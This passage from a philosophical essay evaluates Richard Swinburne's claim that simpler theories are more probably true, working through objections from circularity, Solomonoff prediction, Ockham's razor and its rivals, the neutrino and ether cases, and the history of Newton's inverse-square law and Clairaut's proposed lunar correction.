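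According to Apologetics315's *Book Review* (2013), Swinburne also argues in the 1997 book that convenience alone doesn't explain why scientists prefer simple theories, since they still prefer the simpler theory when computers make the complicated one equally easy to use. He could add that people risk their lives on these preferences. An engineer who expects steel to be as strong tomorrow as it was today isn't choosing that belief for convenience. This reply shows that the preference concerns what people believe, though it doesn't show that the belief is justified.

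Swinburne distinguishes several kinds of probability. Statistical probability is a proportion, such as the proportion of coin tosses that land heads. Physical probability measures how strongly present conditions tend to produce an event. His thesis about simplicity concerns logical probability, which measures how far evidence supports a claim. He thinks questions about such support have objectively correct answers, though seldom precise ones. He therefore claims to know a priori that a given body of evidence supports a simple theory better than a complicated one, not that the world is simple or that most simple theories are true.

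This makes the thesis easier for an empiricist to accept, since it is a claim about evidence instead of nature. But it leaves open whether theories that count as well supported by these standards tend to be true. Göhner and colleagues say that Swinburne "still owes us an a priori argument" for the link between simplicity and truth. Swinburne would reply that no such argument is possible for a basic principle. If we could derive the principle from something else, that would be the basic principle, and critics could ask the same question about it.

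Other philosophers have found this reply attractive. King mentions Sober's suggestion that simplicity may be like rationality, in that nobody can answer "why be rational?" without already relying on reasons. King also quotes J. J. C. Smart, who was tempted to say that we must just accept simplicity, as we accept induction, if we are to believe anything about the universe. Smart resisted because he thought another philosopher had come close to justifying induction.

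Even if the reply is right, it shows only that justification has to stop somewhere, not that the stopping point is an a priori truth. We might instead treat it as an assumption that we cannot do without. Colin Howson, a philosopher of probability whose view Swinburne describes, holds that the rules of probability determine only which opinions are consistent with one another. On this view, the result of a calculation is no more certain than the prior probabilities used in it.

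Swinburne finds this unacceptable because it permits someone who has seen the sun rise countless times to assign a probability of 0.99 to the claim that it will never rise again. The person's opinions are consistent as long as they also assign a probability of 0.01 to its rising again at some point. Most of us would call this person crazy, and Swinburne concludes that there must be correct standards beyond consistency. At the end of the 1997 book, he argues that either science judges theories irrationally or the principle of simplicity is an a priori truth. Howson's position shows that there are other options. A scientist can reason well from assumptions that nobody can prove, and can reject crazy assumptions without an a priori argument against them.

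### The appeal to past success

Swinburne calls the preference for simplicity a priori. A natural objection is that we learned to trust simplicity from experience. Simple theories have done well in the past, so we can expect them to do well in future. If this were a good argument, the preference would rest on observation, and Swinburne would be wrong.

According to Apologetics315, Swinburne replies that the argument from past success relies on the preference for simplicity it is meant to justify. The historical record fits the generalization that simple theories tend to succeed, but it also fits the generalization that theories succeed when they come from Greeks in bathtubs, Englishmen watching apples fall and Germans working in patent offices. We learn the lesson about simplicity from Archimedes, Newton and Einstein because it is the simpler lesson.

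The circularity is a serious problem because people with different preferences could argue in the same way. Someone who expects every pattern to break tomorrow, for example, would conclude from the past success of simple theories that complicated ones are about to succeed instead. Each side's rule supports itself, so the record of past successes cannot show which rule is better.

The record is also less clear than the suggestion requires. Scientists often try simple theories first, so many of the theories remembered as successes were bound to be fairly simple. Simple theories have failed too, including the theory that light travels infinitely fast. To compare success rates, we would need to know how often simple and complicated theories failed, which we cannot learn from famous discoveries.

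Tapp notes that Swinburne supports his thesis with many illustrations from the history of science. Swinburne can use these to show that scientists judge by simplicity, but not as evidence that doing so leads to the truth, since he has ruled out that argument as circular.

### Can mathematics supply the preference?

Swinburne says that mathematics cannot justify the preference for simplicity either, because no truth of logic determines which way to extrapolate. The best-known attempt to prove otherwise is based on a theory of prediction that R. J. Solomonoff developed in the 1960s. *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, 2016) examines it.

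If a general-purpose computer runs a program made of random 0s and 1s, the chance that it is a particular 10-digit program is 1 in 1,024, and the chance that it is a particular 20-digit program is about 1 in a million. The computer is therefore more likely to print a sequence that a short program can produce, such as a long row of 1s, than one that requires a long program. Solomonoff used these probabilities to predict the next digit of a sequence. In 1978 he proved that the predictions almost certainly approach the correct probabilities, provided that a computer could at least approximate the process that generates the data. This seems to imply that a preference for simplicity leads to the truth.

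Sterkenburg shows that the proof does not support this conclusion. We can describe exactly the same prediction methods without mentioning simplicity. Each method lists all the processes that a computer could approximate, gives each one a prior probability above zero in a way that a computer could also approximate, and uses Bayes' theorem to update the probabilities as digits arrive. Any such method will eventually predict well, assuming the true process is on the list. The guarantee comes from this assumption, which is not about simplicity.

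The length of a program also depends on the computer, so a sequence that needs only a short program on one machine may need a very long one on another. Sterkenburg explains that choosing a machine amounts to choosing prior probabilities, and sees no principled way to pick the right machine. In the long run the choice makes no difference to the predictions, but the long run can be arbitrarily long. The same difficulty could arise for a more recent attempt, *General Mathematical Proof of Occam's Razor* (2025), which covers all models that one could write in a general-purpose programming language and recommends that scientists report exactly how complex each new model is. If they measure complexity by program length, the result will depend on the language they choose.

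Swinburne thinks Solomonoff's measure gives roughly the same results as his own for theories about the same properties. But he says it gives no way to compare theories about different properties. For example, Newton's law of gravity and the law of electrical force have the same mathematical form, and so do "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". He would use accessibility to distinguish the last two, so the difficulties with accessibility apply here too.

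### Why the probabilities must tail off

Another mathematical argument, which does not need computers, builds on the point that the probabilities of the equations in Wrinch and Jeffreys's infinite list must shrink toward zero. Among theories that exclude one another, at most ten can have a probability of 1/10 or more, and at most a thousand can have one of 1/1,000 or more.

If we list the theories from simplest to most complex, and only finitely many come before any given theory, then every theory beyond some point must have a probability below one in a thousand, and every theory beyond a later point must have a probability below one in a million. The probabilities approach zero as complexity increases, which looks like a proof of Occam's razor.

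The blog post *blunt razor* makes the result more exact. For any theory with a probability above zero, only finitely many others can break the razor's rule by being more complex and more probable, or simpler and less probable. This is because only finitely many theories are more probable than that theory, and the post assumes that only finitely many are simpler.

But the probabilities must eventually fall toward zero in any ordering, and a complicated theory could come first, as with the list of equations. We cannot always give the more complex theory the higher probability, because there is no most complex theory to put at the top. But we could give the highest probability to laws with about fifty terms, and lower probabilities to simpler or more complex laws. There would be only finitely many exceptions to the razor, as the proof requires, but they could include every theory that anyone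 will ever write down.

The argument may also not apply to Swinburne's own ordering. He ranks whole numbers as simpler than fractions. Suppose we are comparing laws on which each weight stretches a spring by a fixed number of centimetres. A law with the number 1/2 would then have infinitely many simpler rivals, with the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on. If all of these rivals were more probable, the law with 1/2 would need a probability of zero, since otherwise the total would exceed 1. No evidence could then raise its probability under Bayes' theorem, although there is nothing odd about such a spring. Swinburne could reply that 1/2 is no more complicated than a huge whole number, because people can understand it by understanding 1 and 2. But he would then have to give up his general claim that whole numbers are simpler than fractions.

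Swinburne does not rely on the tailing-off argument, and he accepts an idea that undermines it. In an appendix to his 2002 piece, he considers a desk whose length is some exact fraction of a metre between 2 and 3 metres. There are infinitely many such lengths, and we may have no reason to think one more probable than another. Their probabilities must add up to 1, but if each length has the same ordinary probability, the total is infinite, or zero if that probability is zero. He solves this with infinitesimals, which are numbers greater than zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number. Infinitely many equal infinitesimals can add up to 1, so infinitely many theories could start out equally probable and the probabilities would not have to tail off. *blunt razor* acknowledges that its proof does not work if we allow infinitesimals.

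### What survives

Swinburne is right that the data alone cannot settle which theory to prefer, as the spring showed. Miller (2015) argues similarly that underdetermination and the puzzle about grue need some kind of solution, and that features of theories themselves must affect their prior probabilities. Sober, Howson and two other contributors to the 2002 volume all reject a priori standards for prior probabilities, but Swinburne thinks even they would agree that, in practice, most of us take only certain hypotheses seriously before we begin to calculate.

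Swinburne expresses this preference as a higher prior probability for simpler theories, but it can take other forms. Belot's *Curve-Fitting for Bayesians?* shows that some ways of using simplicity to choose between curves do not correspond to any prior probabilities in the standard Bayesian framework. Someone could therefore follow a rule that favors simple curves without holding that simple curves are more probable.

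In the abstract of his essay, Swinburne claims that the simplest hypothesis is more likely to be true than any other, and that its predictions are more likely to be true than those of any other. The second claim does not follow from the first. Suppose that after three readings, the straight-line law for the spring has a probability of 10%, and 18 more complicated laws have a probability of 5% each. The straight line is the most probable law, but the other 18 might all predict a stretch of 14 centimetres for the fourth weight and disagree only about later weights. Then 14 centimetres would have a probability of 90%, and the straight line's prediction of 8 centimetres only 10%. To justify our confidence in simple predictions, Swinburne needs simple theories to be much more probable than large groups of their rivals combined, and his argument does not show that they are.

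The argument's best example also fits both Swinburne's view and his critics'. The rival to general relativity adds a change in the laws that explains no observation. Someone who thinks complexity is a fault only when a theory does not need it can reject the rival for that reason, without accepting Swinburne's ranking of theories whose parts are all needed.

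## Simplicity as having no more complexity than is needed

We have to know what a part of a theory must do to count as needed before we can apply the need criterion to theories less contrived than the changing rival to general relativity.

### When a part of a theory does some work

A part of a theory is idle if the theory would predict and explain as much without it. According to the need criterion, idle parts are the only complexity that counts against a theory, however complex the rest of it is.

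A part does predictive work if the observations are more probable on *T* than on *T* − *P*. Adding Neptune, for example, made the observed orbits of the other planets more probable. Only observations that people have actually made count. Almost any addition to a theory yields some new prediction, so if untested predictions counted, almost no part would be idle. The extra term in the spring law does no predictive work until someone hangs a fourth weight.

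Explanatory work is harder to define. A printed table of high tides for a single harbour may be as accurate as a calculation from the Moon's gravity. If we kept the table and gave up the theory of gravity, we would lose no predictions for that harbour, but we would no longer know why the tides come when they do. So we can say that a part *P* does explanatory work if some observed fact has a cause or reason according to *T* but not according to *T* − *P*.

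Whether a part is idle also depends on what else the theory contains. A flat battery would explain why a car's headlights are off, and so would burnt-out bulbs. If a theory includes both, each is idle because the other would be enough to explain the headlights, but we cannot remove both. King quotes a rule for such cases from Elliott Sober's 1981 paper on parsimony: reject the explanation that we do not need for anything else. If the radio is dead too, we need the flat battery to explain that, so we can reject the burnt-out bulbs. If the headlights are the only thing wrong, the need criterion does not favor either explanation.

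### Chatton's rule

Walter of Chatton, a contemporary of Ockham, proposed a counter-rule to Ockham's razor. If three things are not enough to make a statement about things true, he said, we must add a fourth, and so on. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the two rules are consistent, because Chatton's guards against explaining too little and Ockham's against positing too much. Kant accepted a version of the razor and also warned against rashly reducing the variety of entities.

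Chemistry illustrates both rules. One litre of oxygen combines with two litres of hydrogen to make two litres of water vapour. Amedeo Avogadro supposed in 1811 that equal volumes of gas, at the same temperature and pressure, contain equal numbers of molecules. If so, each oxygen molecule has to supply the oxygen for two molecules of water, which it could not do if it were a single indivisible atom. So by Chatton's rule we add a second atom. Four atoms would fit the volumes equally well, with two going into each molecule of water, but the volumes give us no reason to suppose four, so by Ockham's rule we stop at two.

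Together, the two rules come close to the need criterion. They work well here because the number of atoms varies on a single scale, and two is the lowest number that fits. When rival theories posit different kinds of things, several of them may each posit enough and no more.

### Mill against Hamilton

In his *Principia*, Newton adopted the rule that we should admit no more causes than are true and sufficient to explain what we see. The reason he gave, "Nature is pleased with simplicity", is a claim about the world rather than a rule about what to accept. In the nineteenth century, Sir William Hamilton and John Stuart Mill disagreed about whether Ockham's razor involves a claim about the world.

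Hamilton wrote, in a passage Roger Ariew quotes in a historical study of the razor, that we should assume neither more causes nor "more onerous causes" than we need to account for the phenomena. Mill could have accepted most of that. Grünbaum (2009), in *Why Is There a World AT ALL, Rather Than Just Nothing?*, reports that they disagreed about the basis for the rule. Hamilton thought the razor expresses a truth about the world, that its constitution is simple, while Mill thought it only requires us to have evidence for our beliefs. Grünbaum agrees with Mill, and uses the point to argue that the simplicity of an empty world would be no reason to expect one.

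Mill's reading has the advantage that the rule would be sound even in a very complicated world. An entomologist with good evidence for hundreds of thousands of beetle species can believe in all of them without breaking the rule. John Norton takes a similar view in *Simplicity as a Surrogate*. He argues that the razor fails as a rule for keeping the number of entities small, because there is no clear way to count them. He reinterprets it as the truism that we should not infer more entities than the evidence warrants.

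But a rule about evidence has no special connection with simplicity. Mouse droppings in a larder are evidence of at least one mouse. Mill's rule forbids us to assert either that there are two mice or that there is only one, since we have no evidence for either claim. Someone who catches one mouse and puts the traps away is assuming that there are no more, which the rule also forbids, and must be relying on knowledge of mice or on a preference for smaller numbers.

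### Thales and Mendeleyev

Grünbaum's main example of a successful complicated theory is Dmitri Mendeleyev's periodic table of 1869, which arranged about sixty chemical elements. Thales, a Greek philosopher of the sixth century BC, held that everything is water. Grünbaum calls Thales' chemistry "overwhelmingly simpler", but Mendeleyev's is far more likely to be true. Grünbaum uses this example against J. J. C. Smart's hope that simple theories are objectively more likely to be true than complex ones. He adds that Einstein's theory of gravity is more likely to be true than Newton's, even though Einstein's equations are harder.

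Swinburne can reply that his thesis compares theories that fit the data equally well, and these two chemical theories do not. Thales' theory that everything is water gives us no reason to expect that iron rusts and gold does not. Mendeleyev's table organized the known properties of the elements, and he used it to predict the properties of undiscovered ones. The philosopher of chemistry Eric Scerri, who studied the table's acceptance with John Worrall, denies that their work favored prediction over accommodation, which is the fitting of already known facts. Under the need criterion, a theory may have the complexity it needs for either task, and Thales' theory does very little of either.

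The example does little damage to Swinburne's view, because we could give simplicity enormous weight and still agree with Grünbaum about chemistry. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that simplicity makes Thales' theory a million-to-one favorite before anyone looks at the evidence. Suppose also that 20 independent chemical facts are each ten times as probable on Mendeleyev's theory as on Thales'. Multiplying 20 tens together gives a likelihood ratio of 10²⁰, so the final odds are 10²⁰ ÷ 10⁶ = 10¹⁴, or a hundred trillion to one, in favor of Mendeleyev's theory.

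The example therefore refutes the claim that the simpler of any two theories is more probable whatever the evidence, but it does not affect the claim that the simpler theory is more probable when the two do equally well in other respects. Grünbaum knew the difference, since he quotes Swinburne's thesis with all its conditions in *Is Simplicity Evidence of Truth?*

To test Swinburne's thesis, we would need a version of Thales' theory that fits the data as well as Mendeleyev's. Suppose water comes in about sixty permanent forms, each of which behaves exactly like one of the elements. This theory fits the data equally well, but it is no longer simpler, because it has as many kinds of stuff as Mendeleyev's and adds the claim that they are all really water. If that claim explains nothing, Swinburne and his critics will both reject it. But a claim of common composition can explain something. Physicists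 later found that the atoms of every element consist of protons, neutrons and electrons, and this explains much of the pattern in the periodic table.

### Silence, denial and improbability

Once we agree that a theory does not need one of its posits, we can decline to say whether the posit exists (Sober's razor of silence), deny that it exists (his razor of denial), or say that it probably does not exist. These responses are easy to confuse because an elementary result in probability seems to support all three.

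The Stanford Encyclopedia's example adds unicorns to quantum mechanics, the physics of very small things. Let *Q* be quantum mechanics and *U* the claim that unicorns exist. Then:

probability of (*Q* and *U*) = probability of *Q* × probability of *U* given *Q*

Suppose that quantum mechanics (*Q*) has a probability of 0.9, and that the claim that there are unicorns (*U*) has a probability of 0.7 given *Q*. The combined theory then has a probability of 0.63, so adding unicorns has made it less likely to be true. This is a good reason to say nothing about unicorns, but not to deny that they exist, because quantum mechanics combined with the claim that there are no unicorns has a probability of only 0.27. Adding *U* lowers the probability of the theory even for someone who thinks unicorns more likely than not. To think them improbable, we need a figure below 0.5 in place of 0.7, and to deny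 them we need one close to zero, which we have to get from something other than this arithmetic.

Physicists have sometimes thought that something probably exists even though no theory needs it. Every known magnet has both a north and a south pole. In 1931 Paul Dirac showed that quantum mechanics allows but does not require single magnetic poles, and said of this possibility that one would be surprised if nature "had made no use of it". Many physicists accepted this reasoning. The historian Helge Kragh compared it to eighteenth-century arguments for mermaids, which people assumed to exist because no known law of biology ruled them out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Simplicity* call the comparison slightly unfair, because claiming that mermaids live on Earth now is much riskier than claiming that a single magnetic pole exists somewhere at some time.

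Withholding judgment is also less useful for laws than for things. We can do physics without an opinion about unicorns, but we cannot predict the stretch for the fourth weight without an opinion about whether the spring law has the extra term. Under Mill's rule, we can say the term is absent only if the first three readings count as evidence about the fourth, and whether they do is the original question.

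### Sober's principle and the ether

In his 1981 paper, quoted by King, Sober argued that we should hypothesize that an entity does not exist if positing it is "to no explanatory point". His example is the ether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists thought carried light waves. Einstein's special theory of relativity, published in 1905, did not leave the ether's existence open. Einstein assumed that light in a vacuum travels at the same speed for every observer, however the observer is moving. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, this leaves no room for a universal standard of rest, which the ether was supposed to provide.

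The ether is a poor test of Sober's principle. Physicists who accept special relativity can deny that the ether exists because the theory implies that it does not, so they do not have to argue from its uselessness.

It is also not clear that the ether explained nothing in the theory that Einstein's replaced. Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré developed a theory that kept the ether and agreed with the observations. In their theory, a rod moving through the ether at speed *v* shrinks to √(1 − *v*²/*c*²) of its length at rest, where *c* is the speed of light. At 60% of the speed of light, a metre rod would be 80 centimetres long. This shrinking helped explain why experiments had failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether.

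The encyclopedia gives other reasons for preferring Einstein's theory. Lorentz and Poincaré had repeatedly patched theirs to fit the observations, without independent physical grounds. They also held that measured lengths need correcting for motion through the ether, although nobody could detect that motion or know how large the correction should be. Because Einstein's theory had these other advantages, we can't tell how much it mattered to physicists that it left out the ether and so posited one thing fewer.

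Under Sober's principle, we *hypothesize* that the entity does not exist, which is weaker than being sure of it. The encyclopedia describes a policy of this kind that Oliver Schulte has defended. Suppose physicists are looking for a new particle and want a method that reaches the truth in the long run with as few changes of mind as possible. If they conjecture that the particle does not exist until an experiment detects it, they will change their minds at most once. If they start by conjecturing that it exists and give up after a million failed experiments, they may have to change their minds twice, because the two-millionth experiment could detect it.

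A physicist could follow Schulte's policy while thinking that the particle probably exists, so the policy does not show that undetected things are improbable. Simon Fitzpatrick also questions why long-run success should matter to someone who wants to know the result of the next experiment.

According to the encyclopedia, the geography of animals and plants is a better test of the razor. In 1761 the French naturalist Buffon proposed that areas separated by natural barriers have different species. There were exceptions, such as remote islands that share species with distant continents. Darwin explained these by supposing that winds, ocean currents and floating ice occasionally carry organisms across a barrier. Other naturalists proposed land bridges that had since disappeared, and in the 1950s Léon Croizat proposed that the movement of land had separated populations that once lived together.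 Critics said that the land bridges went beyond the evidence, and much of the debate was about whether dispersal could explain the facts without them.

Geologists have since established that continents move. A biologist in 1950 who denied that moving land had separated species was therefore mistaken, but one who simply didn't assert it was not. The case also shows that whether added complexity is needed can be a matter of judgement. Whether biologists needed to suppose that land had moved depended on how likely it was that particular plants and animals had crossed an ocean, and informed people disagreed about that.

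### Legs and wheels

How much complexity a theory needs depends on how much we ask it to explain. In an example from Smart that King discusses, an explorer who discovers a new animal does not expect it to have wheels, even though walking requires a far more complicated mechanism than rolling. Smart's explanation is that a theory of how legs evolved may be much simpler than a theory of how wheels evolved.

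If we look at the animal alone, the need criterion does not tell us whether to expect legs or wheels. A leg's joints and muscles all help the animal move, so they are needed as much as an axle would be. Someone who counted parts would expect wheels. The need criterion favors legs once we include the animal's ancestors. The animal could have inherited its legs, so they require no addition to what biologists already accept. Wheels would require a new evolutionary history, and Smart sees none that is even remotely plausible.

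King concludes that we should apply the razor to theories and not to objects by themselves, where it can give the right answer only by luck. This is a good objection to anyone who expects each thing in the world to be as simple as possible, but not to Swinburne, who considers a hypothesis's fit with background evidence as well as its simplicity. The explorer is also probably not comparing theories of evolution at all. Zoologists have described a great many animals, none of them with wheels, and that is enough reason to expect the next one to have legs.

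### One neutrino or seventeen million

The need criterion has more trouble with rival theories that explain the same facts with different numbers of things. In an example from the notes to the encyclopedia's article, either twelve rabbits or one deer and three rabbits might have damaged a lawn. The theory with the deer has fewer animals but more kinds of animal. If each group would have eaten exactly the missing grass, neither theory includes an animal it does not need, so the need criterion does not rank them.

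Daniel Nolan's 1997 paper on the number of things a theory posits has an example from physics. In beta decay, a radioactive atom emits an electron. Particles carry a quantity called spin, and physicists in the 1930s found that the total spin before the decay was ½ more than the spin of the particles they could observe afterwards. They proposed that an unobserved particle, the neutrino, carried off the missing ½. But two particles with a spin of ¼ each would do equally well. In general, so would *n* particles with this spin:

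spin of each particle = 1/(2*n*)

King repeats Nolan's most extreme version, which has seventeen million particles. Each would have a spin of 1/34,000,000.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, citing Nolan and Eric Barnes, that it is too quick to call nearly all of these particles superfluous, as most people would. In the theory with two particles, each supplies half of the missing spin, so removing either leaves a spin of ¼ unaccounted for. In the theory with seventeen million, removing any one also leaves some of the spin unaccounted for. By the definition given earlier, none is idle, so the need criterion gives us no reason to prefer one neutrino. Avogadro's molecules, which Nolan also discusses, raise the same difficulty once we consider weight as well as volume. Four light atoms could share the weight of an oxygen molecule just as small neutrinos could share the spin.

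We could accept this result. The philosopher David Lewis thought it good for a theory to posit few kinds of thing, but recognized "no presumption whatever" in favor of fewer things of the same kind. Nolan instead takes the obvious preference for positing one neutrino rather than more as a reason to think that positing fewer things is a virtue in a theory.

Alan Baker, who wrote the encyclopedia's article, offers an explanation that a defender of the need criterion might prefer. He thinks that a theory with one neutrino of spin ½ explains more than a theory with ten of spin 1/20. Physicists in the 1930s were studying many kinds of particle decay, and they had never found a missing spin of 1/20. If each beta decay produces only one neutrino, we can explain this by saying that no particles have so small a spin. We cannot say that if we posit ten of them, so we would have to add something else,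 such as a law that these particles always come in groups of ten. Baker concludes that the preference for fewer things, at least in cases like this, is part of a more general preference for theories that explain more.

This improves on saying that the extra particles are idle, because it identifies a fact that the two theories do not explain equally well. But the single neutrino doesn't explain the fact by itself either, since there could still be other particles of spin 1/20 that turn up in other decays. The single-neutrino theory has to add that there are no particles with very small spins, and the ten-particle theory has to add that such particles always come in tens. With these additions, both theories lead us to expect what physicists found. Baker still prefers the single neutrino because the law about groups of ten makes the overall explanation less simple. He has replaced a preference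 for fewer particles with a preference for simpler laws, and Swinburne lists both.

The actual neutrino is an easier case than the philosophical one. Quantum mechanics allows only spins that are whole-number multiples of ½, so physicists can reject particles of spin ¼ or 1/20, which do not fit the background evidence. Three particles of spin ½ would be allowed, with two of the spins cancelling out. But the cancelling pair would contribute nothing to the missing spin, so unless it explains something else, it is an ordinary case of unneeded complexity.

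Lina Jansson and Jonathan Tallant use probability to give another reason for favoring small numbers. Suppose a known planet's orbit is disturbed in a way that one unseen planet would explain. Several unseen planets could produce the same disturbance, but most arrangements of them would not. The observations are therefore less probable if we suppose only that there are several unseen planets than if we suppose there is one. A critic of Swinburne can use this argument without any general preference for fewer planets. But as with the manuscript pages, a theory that specifies the right arrangement from the start predicts the observations just as well.

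### What "explains" and "part" bring with them

Baker's argument shows how a preference for simplicity can be built into the meaning of "explanatory". Suppose a theory explains more if it derives many facts from one law instead of having a separate law for each. The need criterion then favors unified theories, as most scientists do. But Swinburne counts having fewer laws as a facet of simplicity, so a critic who counts it as explanatory power has accepted part of Swinburne's ranking under a different name.

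The critic could reply that unified theories give better explanations but are not therefore more likely to be true. This reply is consistent, but it changes the purpose of the need criterion. We could still use the criterion to judge which theories explain well, but a theory's failure to explain would no longer be a reason to disbelieve it, so we could not use the criterion to reject the doctored version of general relativity as improbable.

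If we left explanation out and said that we need only what helps to predict the observations, we would not need physics, because a complete list of everything anyone has ever observed would yield all of those observations. Critics of Swinburne do not want to replace physics with a list, so they need some notion of explanation that makes theories worth having and does not favor simple ones.

A similar difficulty arises about what counts as a part. The claim that Einstein's equations will still hold tomorrow explains no observation, and neither does the change in the changing rival to general relativity, which the need criterion seemed to rule out for that reason. If we divide each theory into a part about the past and a part about the future, the parts about the past are the same and explain all the observations, while the parts about the future have explained none so far.

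Nobody ordinarily divides general relativity this way. One set of equations covers both periods, so its continuing to hold does not seem like an additional part of the theory, whereas a new set of equations does. This way of counting is sensible, but it already favors one set of equations over two. To reject the rival without relying on simplicity, a critic would have to justify this way of counting on other grounds, perhaps from what physicists have learned about gravity.

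## Newton's inverse-square law against other force laws

Newton's law of gravity is a good case for examining how far evidence can decide between theories and how far the choice depends on simplicity, because physicists have proposed several alternatives to the law and compared them with observation. The law says that the pull between two bodies weakens with the square of the distance between them, so at twice the distance it is a quarter as strong.

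Swinburne compares Newton's law with one he made up, in which the exponent is 2.00000000001 instead of 2. He thinks we should prefer 2 if both laws explain the data equally well within the accuracy of our measurements. This comparison is cleaner than the one about the manuscript pages because the two laws differ only in elegance. Both cover the same bodies, relate the same quantities and give an exact exponent, so they have equal scope and neither posits more than the other. Under Swinburne's rule about what has to be understood first, 2 is simpler because it is a small whole number.

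### Three kinds of rival

Observation has ruled out many exponents. Discover's *The Inverse-What Law?* quotes an analysis that used only the positions and velocities of the eight planets on 1 April 2009. It found, with 95% confidence, that the exponent lay between 1.989 and 2.052. We can therefore reject an exponent of 2.1 without appealing to simplicity, because the planets do not move as it predicts.

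Swinburne's invented law is a near rival, meaning that its predictions differ from those of Newton's law by less than the measurement error. There are infinitely many near rivals, since any exponent close enough to 2 gives one.

A delayed rival agrees with the inverse-square law wherever anyone has checked, but departs from it later or farther away. One example is a law whose exponent changes from 2 to 3 in 2050, like the changing rival to general relativity. Astronomers have occasionally considered less arbitrary versions. In *Closing the Loop*, the philosopher of science George Smith mentions a suggestion, made before Neptune was discovered, that the inverse-square law might not hold as exactly beyond Saturn. This would have helped explain the motion of Uranus, which nobody could account for at the time, whereas no observation supports a change in 2050.

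### From orbits to the exponent

Newton argued for the exponent 2 in two ways. The first starts from Kepler's rule that the square of a planet's period (the time it takes to go around the Sun) is proportional to the cube of its average distance from the Sun. A planet moving in a circle of radius *r* with period *T* accelerates toward the Sun at 4π²*r*/*T*². By Kepler's rule, *T*² is proportional to *r*³, so the acceleration is proportional to *r*/*r*³, or 1/*r*².

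Jupiter, for example, is 5.2 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is. With an exponent of 2, its period should be 5.2 to the power 1.5, or 11.9 years, which matches the observed period. With an exponent of 2.1, the period would be 12.9 years.

The other argument, which Smith describes as more precise, concerns the direction of an orbit. Each planet has a perihelion, the point where it comes closest to the Sun. If the exponent is exactly 2 and nothing else disturbs the planet, the perihelion stays in the same direction from the Sun forever. If the exponent is slightly different, the perihelion gradually moves around the Sun. Newton showed that in a nearly circular orbit with exponent *p*, the angle from one closest approach to the next is:

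360° ÷ √(3 − *p*)

When *p* is 2, the square root is 1 and the angle is 360°, a complete revolution. When *p* is 2.1, the angle is about 379.5°, so the perihelion advances by about 19.5° each orbit.

For an exponent of 2 + δ, where δ is very small, the square root becomes √(1 − δ). Dividing by this is nearly the same as multiplying by 1 + δ/2, so the angle is about 360° + 180δ°. The perihelion therefore advances by about 180δ degrees, or πδ radians, per revolution. This advance is tiny in one orbit but accumulates over centuries.

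Smith points out that Newton never derived the inverse-square law from the elliptical shape of planetary orbits, although textbooks often do. Newton knew that a nearly elliptical orbit does not imply a nearly inverse-square force. A force that grows in proportion to distance also produces ellipses, but with the Sun at the centre instead of at a focus. The centre and focus are close together in a nearly circular orbit, and even Mercury's orbit, the most elongated known at the time, is only 2% narrower than it is long.

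Newton's evidence therefore supported an exponent very close to 2 over the century or so for which he had good observations. To go beyond this evidence, he relied on a rule of reasoning that he added to the third edition of the *Principia*. Under this rule, we should regard propositions gathered from phenomena as "either exactly or very, very nearly true" until other phenomena correct them, despite any contrary hypotheses. Merely proposing an exponent of 2.00000000001 therefore doesn't undermine the exponent 2.

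But Newton's rule is about how scientists should treat a law in their research, and Smith defends it on those grounds. If astronomers treat the law as exact, every systematic mismatch between calculation and observation must have a cause that they can look for. In the eighteenth century, for example, Jupiter and Saturn were straying from their calculated positions. In 1785 Laplace traced this to the planets' pull on each other, which produces a fluctuation with a period of nearly 900 years and shifts Saturn by as much as a degree. Astronomers can treat the law as exact in this way without believing that the exponent is exactly 2.

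The physicist Pierre Duhem, whom Smith quotes, thought that evidence could never establish one exact law. Measurements are approximate, so "any other law representing the same experiments with the same approximation" has an equally good claim to be true. Smith replies that astronomers spent two centuries tracing mismatches between Newton's law and their observations to their causes, and that this supported the law much more strongly than a good fit would. If the law had been a formula that happened to fit, astronomers should have kept finding mismatches without causes.

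This is a strong argument against the idea that the law was just a convenient curve, but it gives no reason to prefer the law to others with nearly the same exponent. If astronomers had used the exponent 2.00000000001 all along, they would have found the same mismatches and the same causes.

### Clairaut's extra term for the Moon

The first serious challenge to the inverse-square law came from the motion of the Moon's apogee, the point where the Moon is farthest from the Earth. The apogee moves around the Earth about once every nine years because the Sun also pulls on the Moon. In the 1740s the mathematicians Alexis Clairaut, Leonhard Euler and Jean le Rond d'Alembert each tried to calculate this motion from Newton's law and got only about half the observed rate. IMCCE's *Une breve histoire de la mecanique celeste I* (2022) gives the calculated advance as 1°31′28″ per revolution of the Moon.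 At that rate, the apogee would take 18 years to go around.

On 15 November 1747, Clairaut told the Paris Academy of Sciences that Newton's law needed an extra term. Bodenmann's *The 18th-century battle over lunar motion* (2010) gives the term as proportional to 1/*r*³, while the history of mathematics site MacTutor gives it as 1/*r*⁴. Either way, it weakens faster with distance than Newton's term. The Sun is about 390 times as far from the Earth as the Moon is. Relative to Newton's term, Clairaut's would therefore be about 390 times smaller at the Sun's distance than at the Moon's if it followed 1/*r*³, and about 150,000 times smaller if it followed 1/*r*⁴. It could change the Moon's orbit considerably while hardly affecting the Earth's.

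A different exponent could not have done this. An extra 1.5° per revolution requires an exponent of about 2.0085 by Newton's formula. Mercury's perihelion would then travel more than one and a half times around the Sun every century, but it actually moves about a sixth of a degree.

The naturalist Buffon attacked Clairaut's term on metaphysical grounds. According to Bodenmann, one of Buffon's main complaints was that the Moon, the Earth and a falling apple would no longer obey the same law, although Clairaut meant his new law to apply everywhere. Euler agreed that Newton's law seemed to fail for the Moon, but he objected that Mercury is so close to the Sun that the extra term would be too large there to fit the planet's observed motion. D'Alembert tried keeping Newton's law and adding a magnetic force, which made the law of gravity simpler than Clairaut's but required one more force.

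On 17 May 1749, Clairaut announced that Newton's law accounted for the whole motion after all. He had left some terms out of his calculation because they seemed too small to matter. Whewell explained in 1833 that these terms produced an effect as large as the one everybody had taken for the whole effect.

Buffon was right to defend Newton's law, and his wish for a single law resembled Swinburne's preference for few laws. But this is weak support for preferring simplicity, because Buffon would have argued the same way if the Moon's motion had really required the extra term. In 1747, the best calculations favored Clairaut. They gave only half the observed motion under Newton's law, so the law appeared to do badly on Swinburne's criterion of yielding the data, and his criteria did not clearly favor it. The need criterion would have allowed the extra term, since the simpler law apparently could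 not predict the motion without it. Both views depend on knowing what a theory predicts, and the mathematicians had miscalculated what Newton's law predicts.

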